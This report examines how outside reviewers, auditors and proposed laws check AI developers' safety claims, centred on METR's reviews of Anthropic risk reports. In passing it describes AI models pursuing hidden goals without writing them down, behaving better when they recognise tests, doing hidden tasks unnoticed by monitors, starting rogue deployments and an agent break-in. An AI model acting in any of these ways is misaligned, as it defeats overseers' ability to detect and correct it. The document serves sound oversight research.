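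Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed trials with checkable answers in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), and the results are fairly encouraging. Delphi groups beat a simple average of individual answers in 12 of 16 studies and did worse in two. They beat ordinary meetings in five of eight studies and did worse in one.

A five-person panel can't fully copy the method, because its members will recognise one another's arguments and need to examine transcripts together. But they can give private estimates before and after discussing the evidence. Publishing both sets would show how much the discussion changed their estimates.

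### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Delphi gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed giving more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. In his "classical model", experts first answer seed questions, to which the organiser already knows the answers. For each question they give a low, a middle and a high value. They should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

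The three values divide the possible answers into four bands. Over 20 seed questions, an expert who judges uncertainty well should have about one true answer fall in the lowest band, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest. In this invented example, three experts answer 20 seed questions and then estimate the chance that agents falsified more than 10% of a set of transcripts.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Weight | Estimate |
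|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 53% | 20% |
| B | 2, 7, 9, 2 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 46% | 40% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.5 | 1% | 95% |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, the organiser compares the share of answers in each band (s) with the expected share (p, which is 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), using I = Σ s × ln(s/p). For expert C, I is about 0.31. Multiplying by twice the number of questions gives 12.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.006 in a standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom).

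The information score rises as an expert's ranges get narrower. Without it, experts could score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, scaled so that the weights add up to 100%. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but eight of the 20 true answers fell outside them when only about two should have, so C gets almost no weight. The unweighted average of the three estimates is 52%, and the weighted average is 30%.

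Researchers still disagree somewhat about whether such weighting helps. Abigail Colson and Cooke tested it on 33 real studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They calculated weights from some of the seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. The weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 26 studies. Cooke was judging his own method, and Robert Clemen's *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) had found no clear advantage in a smaller set of earlier studies. The later evidence is stronger, so weighting probably helps when the seed questions resemble the real question.

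That condition is hard to meet in AI review. An organiser could count how many of 500 transcripts contain a borrowed password, then ask experts to estimate the number. But there is no set of cases with known answers about why an agent broke a rule, and there can't be one for whether a risk is acceptable. A panel could use Cooke's weights for its estimates of rates and weight members equally on everything else.

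### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has produced the longest public series of verdicts on one developer's safety case, reviewing the reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. In its first three reviews, METR divided Anthropic's argument into claims, rated the evidence and reasoning for each, and then stated whether it agreed. It classed its objections as minor, significant or critical, and a critical one would have meant rejecting the report's main conclusion. METR doesn't use Delphi or Cooke's weights.

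| Date | Subject | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | METR agreed that the risk was low | The models might pursue bad goals without writing about them |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" | The model might recognise tests and behave better in them |
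| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | METR agreed that the risk was very low | Anthropic's evidence did not establish this |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | METR agreed that the risk was low | Problems with Anthropic's methods |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research by the models of 15 July | METR agreed that the risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

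METR's *Updates* lists all five. The entry for 20 October follows Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

METR agreed with Anthropic five times in a row, but the details make it less likely that METR approves whatever Anthropic writes. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40%.

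Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but nobody whose answer suggested a lower risk, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It called the published sentence inaccurate and proposed a replacement. METR also wrote a second version of its review, assuming Anthropic would make the correction, but recommended that people read the first version.

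METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. METR was also more confident in its March verdict, given in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

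The January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic discovered only in August, makes the clean record look like weaker evidence than it did in March. The break-in happened before the model's release, so METR's statement about public use was still correct. But the strength of a clean record depends on how thorough the search for incidents was, and in October 2025 METR had already advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting them.

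Readers learn more from the ratings for individual claims than from the overall verdict. In March METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its assessment. Someone who read only the overall verdict, "very low but not negligible", would miss this. The verdict is also vague. Neither METR nor Anthropic put a number on it, so it could mean one chance in 1,000 or one in a million. METR criticised Anthropic's survey for offering staff only broad categories, and the same criticism applies to METR's own verdict.

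### What METR lacked, and what Anthropic changed

For the first review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. METR then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers and so could not repeat them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discloses that METR managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. One interview can't support much of a conclusion. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next.

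The list of assumptions still produced the most useful correction in the series. Anthropic first said that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on its models' chains of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure can teach a model to stop writing down bad intentions, and Anthropic's case relied on being able to read them. The company revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three and nine.

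In March, METR removed two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic made revisions. Anthropic's private answers also changed METR's view of some evidence. One experiment had suggested that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a hidden task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment was flawed and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected flaws.

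These changes show that the reviews improved the reports, but it is much harder to tell whether the reviews made the models safer. For example, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its staff's use of Claude Code instead of 10%, and Anthropic could write a better-argued report without doing that.

### A verdict without most of its evidence

The reviews of November 2026 were the hardest for outsiders to judge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accompanied a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR staff worked on that study from 12 August to 29 October, when they interviewed Anthropic staff and saw internal forecasts and scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024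 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

In some respects, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good model for a verdict. It puts subjective conclusions and measurements in separate sections. It attributes the main estimate to most of the staff on the project and notes the disagreement within the team. It lists reasons the estimate might be too low as well as too high, and states that METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as more information arrived.

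But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and a table showing which evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than it thought ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That is a serious reason, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down, though he also cited commercial sensitivity.

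METR's access let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but concealed how close that estimate was to two.

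The line matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a "dramatic acceleration" of research. In its review, METR called it plausible that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators and a METR colleague of the reviewers, went further. After reading the report and the policy, it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It helps readers to know that someone so close to the work would state the conclusion more strongly.

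### One report on four companies

When METR reviews one company's report, that company chooses which argument METR assesses. For the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR instead chose the question itself. It assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

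METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and then wrote a private report for each company. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR was allowed to disclose, but METR stated that the companies "had no editorial control". METR states at the start of the public version that, except where noted, it left out nothing important to its conclusions.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. It also explained how it weighed different kinds of evidence. For example, it gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour and more to real incidents, some of which the companies had reported privately.

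This procedure is better than the one for the March and May reviews, when Anthropic could veto publication. But a company that controls the evidence still has some influence over how convincing a conclusion looks. If METR had found a serious fault and the company had withheld the proof, readers would have seen an accusation without supporting evidence. A company that expected a bad result could also have declined to take part.

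### Planting cases with known answers

All these verdicts depend on reviewers noticing what is in the records. Planted cases can test this, as they can test a search tool. Airport security managers do much the same when they send fake weapons through the scanners.

Suppose an appointing body wants to distinguish a panel that finds at least 90% of serious cases, as it should, from one that finds only 70%. The body can plant n cases and pass any panel that misses no more than m of them. The result depends on luck as well as skill. A panel that finds each case with probability d passes with probability Σ C(n,k) × (1 − d)ᵏ × dⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to m misses.

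| Planted cases | Finds needed to pass | Chance that a 90% panel passes | Chance that a 70% panel passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 38% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 24% |
| 40 | 33 | 96% | 6% |

Ten cases are far too few, because more than a third of weak panels would pass. With 40 cases, only about one in 20 weak panels would pass, and about one in 20 good panels would fail.

For example, suppose the panel has 400 real transcripts to read, at half an hour each. Someone outside both the panel and the developer adds 40 transcripts with planted misconduct and 40 harmless ones with similar-looking edits. The harmless ones are there to detect whether the panel is flagging everything. The additions increase the reading time from 200 hours to 240. The outsider keeps a list of the added transcripts and removes them before the panel counts its findings. If AI analysis agents do the first search,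 the body can test them on hundreds of planted cases with little extra work, although it would still need to test the human readers separately.

Realistic planted cases are hard to make. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of model misbehaviour, but dropped the idea because the examples didn't closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. METR also doubted the value of an earlier exercise in which auditors had found faults that researchers had trained into a model. Those faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them proved little about whether the auditors could find subtle or rare ones. Similarly, a panel that finds 38 of 40 obvious thefts might still miss a carefully hidden one. The published score should therefore come with a description of the planted cases as well as their number.

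### Repeating the work and correcting it

Planted cases can only test for misconduct that someone has thought of. A second team that rereads some of the real transcripts, as in the Gujarat re-checks, can catch other errors. If it rereads 100 of the 400 transcripts and reaches a different conclusion on ten, the rate of disagreement between the two teams is probably between 5% and 18%. The rereading takes 50 hours, which brings the total for both checks to 90 hours on top of a 200-hour job. That is a lot but seems reasonable for a verdict that could delay a product.

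A second review team must not know what the first concluded. Anthropic published its first sabotage report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with two reviews, one by METR and one by an internal team. Two reviews are better than one, but METR received a draft of the internal review shortly after starting its own. Agreement between the two reviews is therefore weaker evidence than if neither team had seen the other's work.

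When nobody can repeat the work, readers need enough information about the methods to look for mistakes. A useful account would include the search terms, the instructions for any analysis agents, the rules for classifying a case and the number of records the reviewers skipped. METR set a good example by publishing both versions of its reviews with a list of the issues it removed, which lets readers judge each concession for themselves. Declaring interests and rotating reviewers guard against bias rather than error, and these measures work best when someone outside the panel checks them.

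Reviewers also need a way to receive corrections. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Staff, users and other researchers should have the same opportunity, since a company has little reason to correct an error in its favour. An editor who did not work on the review could log each complaint, answer it within a month and leave the original text visible beside any change. The editor could easily handle a complaint about the table in the Hugging Face report whose figures add to 101, but a complaint that reviewers misread an agent's intentions would need a second team.

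Verdicts can also become wrong over time. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state the assumptions it depends on, and that the finding be withdrawn automatically if one of them fails. Similarly, in March 2026 METR asked Anthropic to add the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards.

### What inspectors find in financial audits

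Financial auditing has an inspector of this kind, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Its inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They choose some of each firm's audits, read the files and question the staff. They report a deficiency when the auditors did not gather enough evidence to support their opinion on a company's accounts.

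The board reported that its inspectors found at least one such deficiency in 34% of the audits they examined in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The four largest firms did better, and their combined rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. These are high failure rates for a profession with licences, detailed standards and recurring inspections.

Inspectors mostly choose audits where they expect trouble and concentrate on the most difficult parts, so a deficiency rate of two in five doesn't mean that two in five American audits are bad. The overall rate also depends on how many small firms they visit that year. A deficiency shows that the auditor lacked adequate grounds for approving the company's accounts, but the accounts may still have been right. The rate can also rise because inspectors have become stricter, or fall because firms have learned which files inspectors tend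 to check.

KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, which inspects its audits, and some KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection. They then improved some of those files. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case over this and over cheating in staff training exams. A reviewer of AI transcripts who learned which ones had been planted as a test could similarly take extra care with those, so whoever keeps that list should not be hoping to work for the reviewers.

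The board's position has been insecure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the measure. The board continued with a smaller budget, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and several new members.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, whose standards would need the government's final approval. The PCAOB's record supports the idea, mainly because without its inspections nobody would know how often auditors sign opinions without enough evidence. The record is weaker evidence that inspection improves audits, since the overall rate of such opinions rose for two years before it fell. An AI inspectorate could improve on the PCAOB by choosing some reviews at random and publishing their results separately. Readers could then estimate how often ordinary reviews fail, which they can't do from the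 PCAOB's combined figure.

### Where the chain can stop

An inspectorate also makes mistakes, so its work needs checking, as does the work of whoever checks it. In theory, each layer greatly reduces the number of errors missed. If a panel misses 30% of serious errors, and every later layer catches 70% of those that reach it, 9% remain after the second layer and under 3% after the third.

This calculation assumes that the layers make unrelated mistakes, but in a small field they will share many. If people with the usual training cannot see 10% of errors, adding more reviewers with that training will not bring the share missed below 10%. A third layer of the same specialists is therefore much less useful than one person from another field, or a published file that a hostile critic can search.

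For some questions, the chain of checks can stop early. Anyone can rerun a public test or recount a published table, so nobody has to trust an earlier reviewer's result. The same applies to planted cases once the organiser publishes the transcripts and answers. Confidential records can't be opened to everyone, so checks on them have to end with people whom others trust or can replace.

In financial auditing, the chain of reviewers checking other reviewers ends with people who can be replaced. The PCAOB inspects the auditors, and the SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and standards. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, the SEC can also dismiss the PCAOB's board members without giving a reason. Congress oversees the SEC, and voters choose Congress. Voters and Congress can change the people in charge when the results are bad, even though voters don't reread audit files and most members of Congress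 couldn't. No outside body yet has comparable authority over METR or the other organisations that review AI developers, so nobody can order METR to reopen its review if its November estimate proves badly wrong.

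## Reviewers with legal powers: accident investigators, bank examiners and AI audit laws

In some other industries, reviewers can examine a company without being invited. US accident investigators can subpoena an aircraft manufacturer (legally order it to produce evidence or testify), and bank examiners can read almost any file a bank keeps. Reviewers with legal powers can still depend on others, so the table compares four bodies on six questions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, and examiners from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervise large banks. The Cyber Safety Review Board studied major hacking incidents until January 2025.

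| Body | Who appoints? | Who pays? | Can it compel evidence? | Who controls publication? | Can it stop an activity? | Who can remove reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited AI evaluators | The developer chooses them | Donors or the developer | No | Evaluators write; the developer can redact | No | The developer can end their access |
| NTSB members | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Yes | The NTSB | No | The president, by law only for cause |
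| Federal Reserve bank examiners | A regional Reserve Bank | The Federal Reserve | Yes | The Federal Reserve, which keeps most findings secret | Yes, through Federal Reserve orders | The Reserve Bank |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | The Department of Homeland Security | The department | No | The department | No | The department, at any time |

Invited evaluators depend on the developer for nearly everything, though some get their funding elsewhere. Accident investigators, bank examiners and auditors working under AI audit laws depend on the government instead, which is better only as long as officials want the facts to become known.

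### Accident investigators

The NTSB has five members who serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. Its staff of about 400 can subpoena documents and witnesses, take possession of wreckage and test it.

A manufacturer usually understands its aircraft better than anyone else, as an AI developer does its models. The NTSB uses that knowledge by inviting the manufacturer, along with the airline and the unions, to join the investigation as "parties". The parties send engineers, but not lawyers or insurers, to work in groups led by NTSB staff. These engineers help to recover and test parts and check the factual reports for errors, but they take no part in the analysis. NTSB staff work out the probable cause, and the board's five members vote on it. A party can submit its own theory in writing, and the NTSB puts it in the public file. In the August investigation,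 by contrast, OpenAI commented four times on drafts that contained the investigators' conclusions.

The NTSB can also punish a party that breaks the rules. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight because factory workers had removed it for a repair and put it back without its four bolts. That June, Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about the cause. The NTSB then cut off Boeing's access to investigative information and its right to question witnesses at the upcoming hearing. METR has no comparable sanction against a developer that breaks an agreement.

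A subpoena can't produce records that don't exist. In the same case, Boeing had no record of who removed the panel, and the factory's security video had been overwritten before investigators asked for it. Airliners carry flight recorders because regulators require them. An AI investigator would need a similar rule requiring developers to keep logs, because a right to see transcripts doesn't help if the developer has already deleted them.

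Federal law bars anyone from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although lawyers can still use most of the underlying facts. The rule gives manufacturers less reason to fight every finding. It also lets the NTSB name the most probable cause without the level of proof a court would require. But victims have to pay experts to repeat an analysis that taxpayers have already funded. Lawmakers writing a similar rule for AI would have to decide whether it covered suits brought by states, such as California's against OpenAI.

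The NTSB makes recommendations but can't ground an aircraft or change a regulation. By its own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations, but the rest can go unadopted for a long time. The NTSB first asked for video recorders in airliner cockpits in 2000, and 25 years later US regulators still did not require them.

By 2026, members of the US National Transportation Safety Board could not rely on the wording of the law to keep their jobs if they displeased the White House. The law says the president may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, without publicly giving any of these reasons, and Brown sued. That year the Supreme Court also let the president remove members of several other agencies with similar protection while their lawsuits continued.

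### Examiners who work inside the bank

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners when he proposed them in September 2026. The comparison fits the working arrangements well. At the largest US banks, teams of examiners monitor one institution all year, read its internal reports, meet its managers and warn it in writing about weaknesses.

Bank examiners have legal powers that embedded evaluators lack. A bank can't refuse its examiners a file or end their visit, and obstructing them is a crime. If a bank ignores their warnings, the Federal Reserve can order it to stop an activity. Embedded evaluators can publish more, though. Examiners' ratings and warnings are confidential, so the public usually learns of a problem only when the Federal Reserve takes formal action or the bank fails.

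Critics of Amodei's plan worry that evaluators will come to identify with the company. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, described auditors who get a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise staff who have become their friends.

There is some evidence that this happens to examiners. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, why its supervisors had missed the danger. His confidential 2009 report described a culture in which staff were afraid to speak up and deferred to the banks. The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including the lawyer Carmen Segarra, whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs in late 2011.

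Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to soften the finding, she refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her seven months into the job. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one recording, her team's leader called a Goldman deal "legal but shady", yet the team then raised it with the bank only gently.

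The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed Segarra over her findings. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right. The public heard only a small part of the recordings, and she had chosen what to record. Still, the tapes and Beim's report both suggest capture, even though Goldman had not hired, paid or selected any of these examiners. Legal powers and public funding therefore don't prevent capture, although they help an examiner who wants to resist it.

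The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 had a different cause, since its examiners had found many of the problems. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021, examiners had told the bank that its plans for a sudden loss of deposits were weak. In 2022, they lowered its management rating and started to prepare an enforcement agreement. After more than seven months, they still had not delivered the agreement when customers withdrew $42 billion in one day.

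The review partly blamed a shift in policy that led supervisors to gather more evidence before acting. Michael Barr, who led the review, had some interest in this explanation, because the shift took place under his predecessor. Whatever its cause, the delay is documented, and at the pace of 2026, seven months is long enough for an AI developer to replace its leading model. An AI supervisor would need deadlines that start when it issues a warning, and a penalty for missing them that applies unless someone waives it.

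### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was probably the closest thing the United States has had to an expert panel on digital incidents. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021. It had about 15 part-time members from government and security companies, and no power to compel evidence. The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to give the board subpoena power, but Congress did not.

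Its best-known report, published in April 2024, was about a breach at Microsoft. The previous summer, hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The State Department noticed because it was paying Microsoft extra for more detailed logs, which many other customers didn't have.

The report concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. It also revealed that Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key and later realised that it had no evidence for it. The company corrected its post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Nobody has publicly established how the hackers got the key.

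A panel without subpoena power can therefore be blunt about one of the world's largest companies. Microsoft cooperated, perhaps because the US government is a major customer and was also a victim. The board's deputy chair worked for Google, a competitor, so another member took that role for the Microsoft review to avoid a conflict of interest.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new Trump administration, the department ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board was reviewing a Chinese intrusion into US telephone companies at the time. The department said it wanted to stop misusing resources. No law guaranteed members a term, so the department could remove them without finding fault with their work.

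### What the law provides for AI

By December 2026 there were several AI versions of these bodies, but most were voluntary, not yet operating or only proposed.

| Body | Who appoints? | Who pays? | Can it compel evidence? | Who controls publication? | Can it stop an activity? | Who can remove reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | The Commission | The EU | Yes, including source code | The Commission | Yes, in the EU market | The Commission |
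| Auditor under Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Yes, backed by state fines | The developer publishes a redacted report | No | The developer can hire another |
| Licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer, under rules still to be written | Yes, backed by federal fines | The developer publishes; officials can challenge redactions | No, but the commerce secretary can | The Commerce Department can revoke the licence |
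| Auditor under the White House accord | The developer | The developer | No | No commitment to publish | No | The developer |
| UK and US government AI institutes | The government | Taxpayers | No | The institute, within its agreements with developers | No | The government |

The European Commission has the strongest powers in force. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents don't show whether it is complying or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU. It can demand access to the model through the developer's software interface or by other technical means. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer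 to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, whom the Commission selects for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests. The panel can send the Commission a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, and the Commission can respond by opening an evaluation, even if the developer has not invited one.

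The arrangement has two weaknesses. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its evaluations, so the public may learn only of a fine or a withdrawal. The Act also mainly concerns models that companies offer in the EU, so it is doubtful that it covers an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

### Illinois and California

Illinois was the only place in the United States with an AI law requiring outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). SB 315, which the governor signed in 2026, covers frontier model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must have relevant experience, and the developer must provide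 all the materials the audit needs.

A summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, sets out the main safeguards. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state, within 30 days. Only the state attorney general can seek fines, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone's life is in immediate danger, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

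The law gives auditors better access than most invited evaluators had in 2026. But the audit tests whether a company follows a safety framework that the company wrote itself, so a developer with modest promises can pass more easily than one with ambitious ones. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 took other approaches. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits for injury or property damage. Developers would therefore have had a strong incentive to get certified and an equally strong one to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register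 and accept complaints about misconduct. The register would let the public see who is doing the audits and whether a firm has a history of complaints, though it couldn't ensure good audits by itself.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create two kinds of review. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework, much as in Illinois. Those that have spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to assess whether their safety measures are good enough, including for models they use only internally.

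The bill defines a model as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Congress would at least have set a standard, but the verifier would still have to make much of the value judgement, such as deciding how many medical discoveries or how much economic growth would justify a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the people who bear the risk are the ones who benefit.

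Verifiers would get unredacted records, access to staff and systems, and anything else reasonably necessary for their work. They would have to report at least every six months and describe any material limit on their access. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have less chance to negotiate the wording first. The ordinary yearly auditors would be in a weaker position, because a developer could make them read records on its premises and forbid them from taking notes or making copies. That would make it hard for anyone to recheck their conclusions.

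The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The permitted reasons for redaction are narrower than the "other non-public information" in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, but they include the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover most of what a safety review examines. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction in the public version. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have opted in, could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction they thought excessive. Journalists could not get the full report through a freedom of information request.

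The bill would push verifiers to be strict by revoking the licence of any whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. It would also make licensed verifiers immune from most lawsuits, so they would have less reason to avoid the riskiest companies. Freedman and Hadfield expect licensing to create a market for verification, which insurers could use to price AI risks. But the companies under review would hire the verifiers, and the bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department.

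A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, first for up to 45 days and then for 90 at a time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. This process would be much faster than the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank was. It would also give the final decision to a cabinet member, whom the president can dismiss. The secretary would also appoint the official who licenses the verifiers.

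The bill was still in committee in late 2026. Its original version would have overridden state laws on AI audits, including Illinois's. By December, Trahan, a Democratic sponsor, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, but Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027.

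### Voluntary substitutes

In September 2026 the Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement instead of a law. OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no regulatory requirements.

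The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, and none of its four steps is to publish the auditor's findings. A company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly consultancy and not publishing the report. The accord did have some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its November assessments. It also states that turning these steps into law may make sense later, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies would then find it harder to argue that outside audits are impractical.

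Government AI institutes have more technical skill than most regulators but no power to demand access to a model. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release because developers let them. In June 2026, an executive order set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, 17 months after President Trump revoked a Biden order with mandatory requirements, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Policy can evidently change twice in less than two years, and an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation has little protection from such changes.

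### The case for a federal AI investigator

None of these arrangements would send a public investigator into a company after an incident. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, and officials could then order an extra assessment. But a verifier hired by the developer could carry out that assessment, even if the incident showed that the same verifier had missed something.

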